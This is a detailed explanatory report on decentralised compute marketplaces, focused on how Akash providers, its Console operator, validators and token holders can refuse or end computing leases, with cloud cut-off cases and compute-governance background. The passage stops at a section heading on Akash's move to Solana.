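# Decentralised compute marketplaces and the power to withhold or revoke computing capacity

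## What does it mean to withhold or revoke computing capacity?

In a decentralised compute marketplace, independent owners rent out their computers under shared software rules, and no single company owns all the machines. Akash, Golem and the Render Network are among the better known. People use these marketplaces to host websites, render animation, and train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models, which they might otherwise do through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Software matches customers with machine owners, and a shared digital ledger handles at least part of the payment.

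These marketplaces matter to AI policy because governments and companies have begun to use access to computers to control AI. A cloud company can withhold capacity by turning a customer away, or revoke it by cutting off an existing customer. Without such an intermediary, it is much less obvious who can do either.

### Chips, training and rented machines

The scarce part of an AI computer is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires a great many simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, need the same sort of arithmetic, chiefly multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the current era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began training neural networks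 on GPUs. Large data centres now hold tens of thousands of these chips, several to a computer, and link the computers into clusters that can share one task.

A model learns during training, when a program runs through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training a leading model takes one enormous block of computing, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Inference comes in much smaller pieces, and a modest model may need only one GPU, though a popular service runs many copies at once. If computing is interrupted, a training run can resume from its last saved copy, provided the customer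 can still reach that copy, while an inference service immediately stops working for its users.

Because big clusters are so expensive to build, many AI developers rent machines from cloud companies. The customer opens an account, gives payment details, accepts the terms of service, chooses a type and number of machines, and uses them over the internet. Some customers rent on demand and pay by the second or the hour, while others reserve machines for days or months. The company keeps the hardware and the management software that controls whose programs run on it.

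Heim and colleagues found from interviews and published privacy policies that cloud companies commonly hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, and log which machines each customer used and for how long. The companies usually do not look at a customer's code or data. Customers can fake many of the personal details, but machine-hours are much harder to fake because the company measures them.

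### Refusing a customer and cutting one off

Withholding computing capacity means refusing it to someone before a job starts, while revoking it means taking it away once a job is running. Microsoft's announcement on 4 March 2022 that it was suspending new sales in Russia is an example of withholding, because a halt to new sales takes nothing from a customer whose machines are already on. Revocation tends to do more damage, because by then the customer has data on the machines and often customers of its own.

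Google Cloud's suspension of Railway in May 2026 shows how a revocation unfolds. Railway hosts software for other developers, partly on its own hardware and partly on machines it rents from Google and Amazon. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) give Railway's version of events in *Incident Report*, almost minute by minute. Monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC on 19 May, and nine minutes later staff found that Google had suspended the company's main account. According to Railway, an automated action against many accounts had included its account by mistake and without warning. The machines rented from Google stopped, and the disks became inaccessible. Google restored the account at 22:29, but the disks, machines and network connections each had to be recovered separately. The first machines began to return three hours later, and the whole outage lasted about eight hours.

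Google also cut off access to Railway workloads on machines it did not own, apparently without meaning to. The workloads on Amazon's computers and Railway's own hardware kept running throughout, but the directory that told incoming traffic where to find them was on Google's machines. Once the stored copies of that directory expired, nobody could reach any Railway workload in any region. A marketplace with thousands of independent machines could have the same weakness if they all depended on one directory or one website.

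Nearly all public information about the cause comes from Railway. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) noted that Google had issued no explanation. It also quoted a Railway customer who had made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Providers sometimes cut off a customer because of government action. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. Microsoft halted its services to Nayara the following Tuesday. The Reuters article *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (Verma, 2025) reported that staff email and Teams had stopped working, and that Nayara complained of losing access to its own data without notice, under licences it had fully paid for. Nayara turned to an Indian firm, Rediff, for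 email, but Rediff could not restore the files that Microsoft held. Nayara also went to the Delhi High Court, where its lawyer told the judge days later that Microsoft had restored the services, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara had lost office software and stored files rather than rented GPUs, but a cloud company can close a GPU account in much the same way.

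The German software company SAP had also blocked Nayara's technical support that July, and this dispute lasted much longer. In September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP to restore its services, even though European sanctions were pushing the company to cut Nayara off. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported that the court did not think the EU sanctions prevented SAP from providing the services, and that the suspension appeared, on a first look, to be a breach of contract. The order is interim (Business Today, *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief*, 2026), so the final ruling could differ.

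A company can also act on its own judgement. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told Microsoft's employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, a use that Microsoft's terms of service forbid. Microsoft based its decision on its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, without opening the customer's files.

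That cut-off may have achieved little, since Microsoft could not stop another supplier from replacing it. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and had lost no operational capability. The officials had good reason to play down the damage, but Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also mentions public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

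### Why AI policy relies on compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models, because it is physical while the others are easy to copy and send. They identify four properties that help. Large AI clusters are detectable, since they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. They are excludable, because an owner can keep people off a machine. Computing is quantifiable. The supply chain is also concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating chip design, manufacture and the machinery that manufacture requires. Compute governance is policy that builds on these properties, using access to AI chips and data centres to oversee or restrict AI.

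Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several problems with restricting access to computing capacity. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, and some specialised models could be dangerous while needing very little of it. Restrictions also give people a reason to evade them, intrude on privacy, and risk giving too much power to whoever controls the machines. The researchers recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, and they disagree about which controls, if any, would be desirable.

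Heim and colleagues apply the argument to cloud companies. They compare a cloud company to a bank, which must identify its customers, keep records and block certain payments under anti-money-laundering rules. They propose four roles for cloud companies in AI regulation. The right-hand column below shows how far each role depends on knowing the customer.

| Role | What the cloud company does | Must it know who the customer is? |
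|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, machines and networks against theft and sabotage | No |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of customers and their use of machines | Not for usage totals; yes for tracing an incident to a person or firm |
| Verifier | Checks the customer's identity, the type of job and the amount of computing | Yes for identity; not for the type or size of a single job |
| Enforcer | Refuses, limits or ends access | Not to close an account; yes to keep a particular person out |

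Security is the only role that a cloud company can perform fully without knowing who its customers are. It can often tell a large training run from other work by the number of chips, their steady use and the traffic between them, without identifying the customer. But a customer can split one large run across several accounts or companies, much as money launderers break up a large deposit. Each piece then looks like a modest job, and nobody can add the pieces together without knowing that they belong to the same customer.

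Enforcement has a similar gap. Cloud companies can easily close an account, and routinely do, but its owner can come back under another name. Targeting a particular AI model is harder still, and in 2024 a cloud company could not reliably do it without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues designed the scheme for a small number of very large customers, for whom a thorough identity check is a minor expense. Their American case study rests on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, though the four roles do not depend on the order.

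### Blockchain, tokens, wallets and escrow

The scheme assumes a company that owns the machines, runs the accounts and sends the bills. Strangers who rent computers from one another need some other way to keep accounts and move money, and the marketplaces use blockchains for at least part of this. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), explains that the network groups transactions into blocks and cryptographically links each block to the one before, which makes old entries very hard to alter. A validator is a computer operator who checks and records new transactions.

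A token is a unit of digital value on such a ledger. Customers can pay with tokens, machine owners can earn them, and on some networks token holders vote on the rules, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys needed to spend tokens. The ledger shows a wallet only as an address, a string of characters with no name attached. Escrow is money that software locks at the start of a job and pays to the machine's owner as the service is delivered.

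Anyone can use a public ledger of this kind to see that one address paid another, and how much. Finding out who controls an address requires information from outside the ledger.

### The control points

A control point is a place where a person or body can refuse or stop a job. An ordinary cloud company holds several control points, but in a decentralised marketplace they may belong to different parties.

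| Control point | With an ordinary cloud company | In a decentralised marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Supplies the cloud company | Supplies many separate machine owners, directly or through resellers |
| Machine owner | Usually the cloud company | Independent providers |
| Marketplace operator | The cloud company | A company or foundation that maintains the software, website or rules |
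| Interface | The company's website and tools | A website or app, sometimes one of several |
| Payment system | The company's billing, with banks and card firms behind it | Tokens, wallets and escrow, and the exchanges that sell tokens |
| Ledger | The company's private accounts | A blockchain that validators maintain |
| The state | Can put pressure on any of the above | The same, if it can find them and has jurisdiction |

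Each party's power depends on whether it can refuse a customer, whether it can stop a running job, and whether the customer can go elsewhere. The answers often differ for the same party. A chip seller can refuse a sale, and may also try to control whom its buyers serve. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relays a claim that Nvidia told cloud companies to lease its GPUs only to customers Nvidia had approved. To stop a job on a chip it has already shipped, the seller would generally need restrictions built into the chip. A payment system cannot directly shut down the machine, but a job may still end when payment stops.

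The third question needs the most care, because "elsewhere" has to mean somewhere with enough suitable machines, available in time, and the customer has to be able to move its data there. A refusal from one owner among hundreds matters little to someone who needs a single GPU for an afternoon, but a developer who needs 60,000 chips for three months has very few possible suppliers, and a refusal from any one of them is serious.

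## How does an Akash lease work, and who can end it?

Every job on Akash runs under a lease, a recorded agreement between one customer and one provider. The customer can end the lease at any time, and so can the provider, unless the provider has promised to give notice. A lease also ends if the customer's money runs out. Akash records leases on its own blockchain but has chosen to move to another, Solana.

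### From specification file to running program

A customer begins with a specification file in Akash's Stack Definition Language (SDL). The file names a container image, which is a package holding a program and the files it needs to run. It also specifies the processors, memory, storage and GPUs the program needs, and the most the customer will pay. Akash allows up to 24 GPUs for each service in the file, and the customer can ask for a particular model, such as Nvidia's H100.

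The customer can also limit the choice of providers, for example by region or by auditor. An auditor on Akash is anyone who signs a provider's description of itself on the ledger, so the customer has to decide which auditors to trust. According to Akash Network's *SDL Advanced Features*, the file can require a signature from any one of several named auditors or from all of them.

Once the customer submits the deployment, an order appears on the ledger and the customer's deposit goes into escrow. The order shows the hardware, the conditions on location or auditors, and the price ceiling, but not the program. According to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, the ledger holds only a hash of the manifest, the detailed instructions that the provider receives later. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the instructions change but does not reveal them.

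Every provider runs software that monitors the ledger for new orders and automatically decides whether to bid. According to Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service*, the software compares the order with the provider's attributes, such as its region and GPU models, and checks for enough free capacity. It then reserves that capacity, so that it cannot offer the same GPU to two customers, and calculates a price. Akash Network's *Overview*, which walks through the code, adds that the provider must have any auditor signatures the customer requires and that its price must not exceed the customer's maximum.

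If the order passes, the software sends a bid to the ledger with a deposit of 0.5 AKT, Akash's token. The deposit discourages frivolous bids, and the provider gets it back when the bid closes. If the bid hasn't led to a lease within five minutes, the default limit, the software releases the capacity for other customers.

Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. The customer picks one, not necessarily the cheapest, and the ledger records the lease about six seconds later. The customer's software then sends the manifest directly to the provider over an encrypted connection. The manifest lists the container images, the program's settings and any passwords the provider needs to download private images. The provider downloads the images and starts the program.

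From then on the customer pays for every block, about once every six seconds. Payment is in ACT, a credit pegged to the US dollar, according to Akash Network's *Core Concepts*. Sending a separate payment with each block would overload the ledger, so the escrow software keeps a running total of what the provider has earned, and the provider withdraws the earnings from time to time.

### Refusing a wallet or a program

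A provider refuses a customer by not bidding. It does not have to give a reason, and the customer receives one fewer bid. The order does not show the program, so the provider has to decide based on the hardware, the customer's conditions, the price and the customer's wallet address.

Providers can refuse particular wallets. The provider software passes the customer's address to the step that calculates the price, and a provider may replace the standard calculation with its own script. If the script stops without giving a price, the provider makes no bid. *Designing a Provider Price Script* (figurestudios, 2023), a provider's guide, includes ready-made code for an allowlist, which limits bids to listed addresses, and a blocklist, which excludes listed addresses. The guide suggests that providers could build such lists from a wallet's history on the ledger or from identity checks made elsewhere.

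Akash's own documentation also supports this. An older set-up guide, Akash Network's *Akash Cloud Provider Build With Helm Charts*, has an optional thirteenth step that adds a wallet allowlist to the standard pricing script. Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024) describes the allowlist as a way to keep capacity for one customer, but criticises it for covering all of a provider's machines or none of them. The current bidding software still accepts custom pricing scripts.

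A refused customer can easily evade a blocklist by opening a new wallet, because the ledger will show only an unfamiliar address. An allowlist is much harder to get around, but it turns away every new customer, so it suits a provider with a few known clients better than one that hopes to fill its machines from the open market.

Refusing a particular program is harder, because the provider learns which program it will run only after winning the bid. In the 2026 documentation, the customer still sends the manifest only once the lease exists. An order for eight H100s suggests AI work, but the provider cannot tell from it whether the customer will run a medical model or a tool for writing malware. A provider that objects to the program can therefore only revoke capacity, by ending the lease.

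Some providers do screen programs at that stage. Akash Network's *Operations* lists blocking specific container images as a routine provider task. But an image's name is weak evidence of what will run, because a customer can repackage the same program under another name, or start with a harmless image and download the rest once it is running. Akash's experimental confidential-computing option, which uses hardware to isolate a running program's data in memory, would make later inspection even harder. For now it works only with images that anyone can download, so the provider can at least examine the image.

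Providers have wanted better tools for several years. Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group* met five times between 22 December 2022 and 28 February 2023 to work on giving providers control over the applications on their systems. Its listed leads came from Akash Network's own team and from Praetor, which makes software for providers. In March 2023 Praetor asked Akash's community fund for about $50,000. In its request, *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding*, Praetor promised a moderation interface that would follow the group's specification, a dashboard where providers could close leases and refuse specific wallets, and a way to ban leases by image.

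*Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposes checking programs against a shared database, sorted by region, of applications that the community considers offensive. Each provider could edit the database for its own use. The proposal, AEP-38 in Akash's numbered series of planned changes, is still a draft, with an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. If many providers adopted the database without editing it, its maintainers could keep a program off much of Akash, which no single provider can do now.

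### Closing a running lease

A provider ends a lease by sending the ledger a close message, MsgCloseBid. According to Akash Network's *Provider Lease Management*, this stops the customer's program and the payments, and releases the provider's deposit. Until June 2026, a provider could close any lease at any time, and it still can if the lease has no notice period.

The customer keeps whatever remains in escrow and can recover it by closing the deployment, but may lose any data it has not copied elsewhere. A closure by the provider also pauses the order, so the customer must reopen bidding manually before the program can run again. When the customer closes a lease but leaves the deployment open, a new order goes out automatically.

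A provider's decision affects only the leases on its own machines. Akash customers have no single account that a provider could suspend the way Google suspended Railway's. An evicted customer can use the same wallet to lease from any other provider that bids and has the right GPUs free.

A provider can also automate evictions. Akash Network's *Lease Management* advises providers who do this to write exact allow or deny rules, keep an audit trail, and test the rules before using them to sign real transactions. A badly written rule could close many of a provider's leases by mistake.

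Each closure can now carry a reason. Akash introduced this under AEP-39 because customers tended to blame the provider when a lease ended, even if their own money had run out or their own program had failed. A provider can choose among four codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10000 | The program or the machine is unstable |
| 10001 | The provider is retiring the capacity |
| 10002 | Unspecified |
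| 10003 | The customer did not send a manifest in time |

None of the codes covers an objectionable program, a sanctioned customer or a court order. A provider that evicted someone for one of these reasons would probably choose "unspecified", but it could just as easily claim to be retiring the machine, because the ledger cannot check the reason given. The public record therefore shows that a provider ended a lease but is poor evidence of why, so these codes would be of little use for measuring censorship on Akash.

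Akash's sources give two dates for AEP-39, the proposal to show customers why a lease was terminated. Murty's *Akash Mainnet 14* (2025) includes it in the upgrade of 28 October 2025, and Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report* confirms that this upgrade took place. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) gives a completion date of 10 June 2026. Both dates may be right. The October upgrade added a field for the reason to the ledger, but Akash classifies the proposal as interface work, and showing the reasons to customers could well have taken until June.

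### The notice period

AEP-82, which Akash calls resource reclamation, lets a provider commit to a notice period before it closes a lease. According to Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, providers sometimes need to upgrade hardware, move a data centre or retire old machines. Before the change, they could either cut customers off without warning and damage their own reputation, or keep postponing the work. Customers could not tell which providers would give them time to move.

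The two sides agree on the notice period during bidding. A customer can set a minimum in the specification file, and the ledger then rejects any bid that offers a shorter period or none. A provider may also offer notice to customers who have not asked for it. The lease records the period the provider offered, which can be longer than the customer's minimum. The network currently allows periods from one hour to 30 days, and token holders can vote to change those limits.

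A provider that wants its machine back must first start a notice period by sending a MsgLeaseStartReclaim message, which sets a deadline in clock time. The ledger rejects a close message from the provider unless the notice period has started and the deadline has passed. During the notice period, the program keeps running and the customer keeps paying the full rate. The customer can end the lease at any time. If its escrow runs out, the lease ends immediately, even if the notice period has not ended.

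The change is live. Akash Network's *Mainnet 18* scheduled it for 11 June 2026 as part of version 2.1.0 of the network's software, and the proposal itself gives the same completion date. *Core Engineering* (2026), a later funding request from Overclock Labs, which develops Akash's core software, confirms that the upgrade included the change.

The feature is more limited in practice. According to Akash Network's current provider guide, *Reclamation*, providers offer no notice unless they switch the feature on, and the same notice period then applies to all their bids. They cannot yet charge more for orders that require notice, even though a long notice period may prevent them from renting the machine to someone who would pay more.

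A worse problem is that version 0.1.1 of akt, the command-line program that the guide tells providers to use, cannot send the message that starts the notice period. If a provider offered 24 hours' notice and relied on akt alone, the ledger would keep rejecting its close message for as long as the customer kept paying. Akash Network tells providers to leave the notice feature off unless they have another supported way to start the notice period. That is good advice for most providers until akt changes, and customers who insist on notice can expect fewer bids.

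The notice period can also conflict with content moderation. A provider sees the program only after the lease exists, when the notice period already applies, and the rule makes no exception for a program that the provider finds dangerous or illegal. A provider that had offered 48 hours' notice could give it as soon as it read the manifest, but the lease would still stay open on the ledger for two days. If AEP-38 produces a tool that closes leases for banned programs, its designers will have to address this conflict.

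### A worked example

A company might want a server with eight GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. On 25 November 2026, Akash Network put the price of data-centre GPUs of this size at about $1.67 to $2.73 an hour. At $1.80 per GPU, the server costs $14.40 an hour, or 2.4 cents a block at about 600 blocks an hour.

The company requires at least 24 hours' notice. One provider has not switched the feature on, and another offers 12 hours, so the ledger rejects both bids. A third offers 48 hours, and the company accepts. The lease records 48 hours rather than the 24-hour minimum.

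The lease starts at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. At 09:00 on 10 March, the provider decides to retire the server and starts the notice period, which ends at 09:00 on 12 March. The company has paid $3,110.40 by the time notice starts, and pays another $691.20 if it keeps the lease until the deadline. If the provider tries to close the lease on 11 March, the ledger rejects the message. The lease does not end automatically at the deadline, but the provider can close it at any time from then on.

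| | With 48 hours' notice | With no notice period |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider does at 09:00 on 10 March | Starts the notice | Closes the lease |
| What happens to the program | Keeps running | Stops |
| Earliest time the provider can close the lease | 09:00 on 12 March | 09:00 on 10 March |
| Payment after the provider acts | Up to $691.20 by the deadline | Nothing |
| Total payment since 1 March | Up to $3,801.60 by the deadline | $3,110.40 |

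The sums are slightly approximate, because the deadline follows the clock while payments follow the blocks, which do not arrive exactly every six seconds.

The company can save money by moving quickly. If it finds another provider and closes the old lease at 05:00 on 11 March, after 20 hours, it pays $288 for the notice period instead of $691.20. The ledger also posts a replacement order with the same 24-hour minimum. The company should cancel that order if it has already made other arrangements.

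The customer gets the whole notice period only if it keeps enough money in escrow to pay for it. If it had put only $3,500 into escrow at the start, $389.60 would remain when the notice began. That would pay for about 27 hours, so the lease would end shortly after noon on 11 March, almost a day before the deadline.

Forty-eight hours is plenty of time to restart a chatbot from an image stored elsewhere, but it may not be enough to copy a very large training dataset, or to find another server with eight suitable GPUs if few are free. The customer can use the notice period to look for a new provider, but no provider is obliged to accept the customer.

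### What happens if the provider switches off anyway

The ledger can reject a provider's message, but it can't prevent the provider from switching off a machine in its own building. If the provider cuts the power at 09:05 on 10 March, the program stops, even if the lease doesn't allow it. The lease stays open because the ledger records messages and can't directly detect whether a machine is on. The escrow would keep paying $14.40 an hour until the customer noticed and closed the lease.

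AEP-82 sets no penalty for this. The provider's deposit is only 0.5 AKT and is returned when the bid closes. The provider stands to lose the remaining income from the lease and some of its reputation. Reputation may matter more in future, because Overclock Labs has been developing a verification scheme that lets customers choose providers by verified tier. But a provider that is leaving the business has little reason to care about its reputation or the lost income.

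In 2023, an Akash provider could keep a lease open while the machine behind it was off. The provider software of the time closed a lease after 40 failed attempts to get its program running, so a provider that took machines down for maintenance could lose its leases by accident. In *provider will remove the leases during the k8s maintenance*, andy108369 (2023) advised providers to stop the Akash service on their systems first, so that it would count no failures and the leases would stay open. The aim was to spare customers an unnecessary eviction, but the same method would keep a lease open on a machine that the provider had switched off for any other reason. Later in the discussion, andy108369 reported that leases had closed because network cards failed, and thought this acceptable if it stopped providers charging for a service that had not worked for some time.

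AEP-82 could make that problem worse, since its rule has no exception for broken hardware either. As written, the rule would keep a lease with a notice period open, at full price, even if the machine could no longer run anything. The customer can close the lease at once, but someone has to notice the failure first.

Customers can also benefit when the ledger and the machine don't match. The provider's software is supposed to stop a program when the escrow is empty, but the older set-up guide warns that if a provider checks and withdraws its earnings only every 12 hours, a program could run unpaid for most of that time. Akash's current instructions tell providers to compare the leases on the ledger with the programs on their machines, because a program can remain on a machine after its lease has closed, or not be working while its lease is still open.

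A notice period therefore depends on the provider's willingness to honour it, although the ledger can help the provider do so. Akash designed it for routine disruption, and it is useful for that purpose. It gives no protection if the provider decides to break its promise or if police remove the server.

If a provider goes offline, Akash Network suggests waiting 15 to 30 minutes and then moving to another. It recommends that customers who cannot tolerate the interruption run copies with two or more providers and direct traffic between them. This works even when a provider gives no warning, because the other copy is already running. But it costs more, and the customer has to arrange the traffic routing and keep the copies' data in sync. It also does little for a training run that needs all its GPUs in one building. The best protection for such a run is a recent saved copy stored with someone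 other than that provider.

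## What can the company, validators and token holders behind Akash still control?

Anyone can use Akash's software and ledger without signing a contract with a company. But many customers reach Akash through a website, and Overclock Labs, which develops the core software, appears to run the main one. The company can shut a customer out of its own services, and some customers would then lose every running job. Validators and token holders control the ledger, and most of what they can do there affects all customers at once.

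### The services built on Akash

Homenode lets people rent out Nvidia RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards from home. Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode are a contract between the machine owner and Overclock Labs Inc., which the text confusingly calls "Akash". Owners sign up with a name, an email address and a wallet address. They must declare that they are not citizens or residents of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or certain sanctioned parts of Ukraine, and that they are not on the US Treasury's sanctions list. They do not have to provide an identity document to sign up, so this exclusion may depend largely on their honesty.

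The company can stop paying an owner if it has reasonable grounds to think a machine is fake, misdescribed or too unreliable to be useful. It also reserves the right to close the owner's account, remove the machines and end payments "at its sole discretion and without prior notice". An owner who lost a Homenode account could still try to set up as an independent provider, but that takes more technical work.

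Homenode's terms govern the people who supply machines. Customers are more likely to use the Console, Akash's main website for renting machines. Akash Network announced that it would split the Console in two from 18 May 2026. The main site keeps card billing and managed wallets, whose keys the service holds and uses to sign transactions for the customer. Customers who hold their own keys move to Console Air, an open-source version that anyone can run on their own computer. Akash Network's *Console Split* says the combined site had confused both groups.

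Overclock Labs appears to run the main Console. It pays for much of its work on Akash from the community pool, a fund that token holders control. Akash Network's proposal 325 lists Console infrastructure among the services that this money covered in late 2025 and early 2026. Homenode's contract also binds machine owners to separate Akash Network terms, hosted on the Console website.

Whatever those terms permit, the Console's design gives its operator, Overclock Labs, a great deal of power. The ledger identifies a deployment's owner by wallet address, and Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* confirms that for Console customers this is the managed wallet's address. The ledger therefore accepts the Console's signature and not the customer's. Overclock Labs could refuse a new job, close a customer's leases with every provider, or stop adding money to the escrow. Console customers therefore have a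 single account that a company can suspend, much as Google suspended Railway's.

Recent changes have made customers more dependent on that account. In September 2026 the Console stopped asking card-paying customers to manage escrow deposits themselves. In November it began moving their specification files out of their browsers and into its own database. This is more convenient, and probably safer, because the browsers had been storing some passwords unencrypted. But a customer who loses the account could now lose the specification files along with the running programs.

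Two other services sell or give away access to AI models rather than to machines. AkashChat is a chatbot that runs on Akash providers' computers. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2025) for AkashChat let the operator suspend suspicious accounts, end access for breaches such as generating malware, and limit anonymous users by internet address. The terms describe an agreement "between you and AkashChat" and do not name the company behind the service.

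AkashML gives other programs access to open models such as Llama and Qwen. Akash Network describes it as managed inference, but again it is unclear which company runs it. The operator could presumably refuse a customer, as any hosted service can. Someone who lost access to AkashChat or AkashML could still lease a machine and run an open model on it.

Overclock Labs also manages GPUs that the community pool paid for. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* would let the company keep 10% of the income from ordinary leases on these machines and 30% from reserved capacity. The GPUs earned an average of $4,950 a day in May 2026, when customers used about 72% of them. As their manager, Overclock Labs can refuse bids and end leases, just as any other provider can. This power matters more when GPUs are scarce, and the proposal describes the market as short of supply.

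### Using Akash without the Console

A customer whom Overclock Labs has cut off can return to Akash with their own wallet by running a copy of Console Air or using the akt command-line program. Akash Network's *Unified Akash Command-Line Interface* describes commands for creating and storing keys, starting and closing deployments, and communicating directly with providers. None of these commands requires a Console account.

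The customer first has to buy AKT, usually from an exchange with its own rules about whom it serves, and convert it to ACT to pay for the lease. Bidding and leasing then work as they do for anyone else. The software also needs to connect to a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger. If the computers usually used for this refused the connection, the customer could run their own.

Overclock Labs can revoke a Console customer's capacity, but it can't keep that person off Akash. The old deployments belong to the managed wallet, so the customer can't take them over with a new key and has to start again from whatever images, files and data they saved elsewhere. A competent developer with good backups could probably be running again within a day. Someone who had only ever paid by card and kept everything in the Console would find it much harder.

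### How Akash changes its rules

Akash built its ledger with Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for making blockchains. AKT holders can stake their tokens, which means locking them up to back a validator and help secure the network. Under the general rules in Cosmos SDK's documentation, each token carries one vote, and if a holder doesn't vote, their chosen validator votes on their behalf.

The October 2025 upgrade shows how the ledger's software changes. According to Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 14 Upgrade* (2025), proposal 308 was submitted on 20 October with a deposit of 1,000 AKT, and voting ran for a week. The proposal specified that the old software would halt at block 23,939,793, and each validator would then install the new version and restart. Akash Network expected the ledger to stop for 60 to 90 minutes. During such a pause nobody can open or close a lease, though programs already on providers'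 machines should keep running.

Validators can veto an upgrade by refusing to install it. Adding a block to the ledger requires the approval of validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so the upgraded network can't operate if validators with over a third refuse the new software. But the value of this veto depends on how carefully they examine the code. The finished release was due about 48 hours before the upgrade, when most of the voting week had already passed. The proposal recommended ready-made software, with the option of automatic downloads. Akash Network's *Akash v1.0.0 Node Upgrade Guide* is more cautious and recommends turning off automatic downloads, compiling the program from its source code and installing it by hand. Validators who download each release automatically are in effect trusting the developers to decide what the ledger runs.

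Some changes reach validators before the public can inspect them. Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 16 Upgrade*, proposal 317, published a security fix on 4 March 2026 that validators had already received as a compiled program, without its source code. This secrecy is sensible because publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, but it means that developers and validators changed part of the software before token holders voted on it. Akash Network's meeting notes record that the vote used the expedited procedure, which Murty had presented as a benefit of the October upgrade.

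Akash now allows some rules to change without a coordinated upgrade. A March 2026 proposal introduced smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger, and Akash Network restricted them so that only a token vote can add new contract code. Akash Network says the contracts avoid weeks of coordination among validators, but they also remove a check, because validators do not have to install anything for a new contract to take effect.

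### Who votes

Turnout in Akash votes comfortably exceeds the quorum, which was 33.4% in the three votes from 2025. The figures below come from Akash Network's *AEP 62, 63, & 64* (2025) and *Decentralized Cloud Foundation Operational Expenses* (2025), the Mainnet 14 proposal and, for the most recent vote, Daodu's *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (2026).

| Vote | Subject | Turnout | Yes | No |
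|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290, June 2025 | Money for new features | 58.7% | 82.1% | 0.01% |
| 306, October 2025 | Money for a foundation | 49.8% | 83.0% | 1.7% |
| 308, October 2025 | Mainnet 14 upgrade | 56.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 346, November 2026 | Moving AKT to Solana | 69.4% | 97.3% | About 1.3% |

Most of the remaining votes were abstentions. The low opposition could mean that token holders approve whatever the developers propose, but Akash also discusses proposals publicly beforehand, and unpopular ones may never reach a vote.

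Turnout measures the share of tokens voted. Because validators vote with the tokens of holders who don't vote, a turnout of 57% could represent thousands of people or a few dozen validators. Akash has about 100 validators, according to Daodu, but power would still be concentrated if a handful of them held most of the stake, and the turnout figures don't show whether they do.

Token holders also decide who gets paid. Overclock Labs asked them for $292,581 for core engineering in the second quarter of 2026, and made separate requests for support work. Proposal 306 gave money to the Decentralized Cloud Foundation, which has existed since Akash began. According to Akash Network's text for that proposal, the foundation wants a more active role as crypto regulation develops. Token holders could put real pressure on both organisations by refusing such requests, but they would then have to find someone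 else to maintain the software.

### Could the ledger block one wallet?

A single validator has very little power over a customer. It can leave a customer's transaction out of the blocks it assembles, but validators take turns, and the next one would normally include it a few seconds later.

Validators who together hold over a third of the voting power could reject every block containing a transaction from a particular wallet, and the other validators would soon start leaving those transactions out. The wallet's owner could then no longer open a lease. A program already running would continue, but the owner couldn't add money to its escrow, and the lease would end when the escrow ran out. Since the October 2025 upgrade, any account with funds can pay into another customer's escrow, so to end the lease the validators would also have to block payments from the owner's friends and colleagues.

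Token holders could in principle block a single address, because they can vote to adopt any software the developers write. The process would be slow and public, so the customer could read the proposal and move to a new wallet before it took effect. Customers can also evade a provider's blocklist by changing wallets.

A rule that applied to everyone could have a larger effect. If token holders required every wallet to carry proof of its owner's identity, validators or providers could exclude a person instead of an address, and opening a second wallet would no longer help a blocked customer. Token votes also set more routine rules, such as the circuit breaker that the March 2026 proposal added to the system that converts AKT into ACT. If the breaker halted conversions, any customer who needed new credit could have trouble paying for leases.

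### The move to Solana

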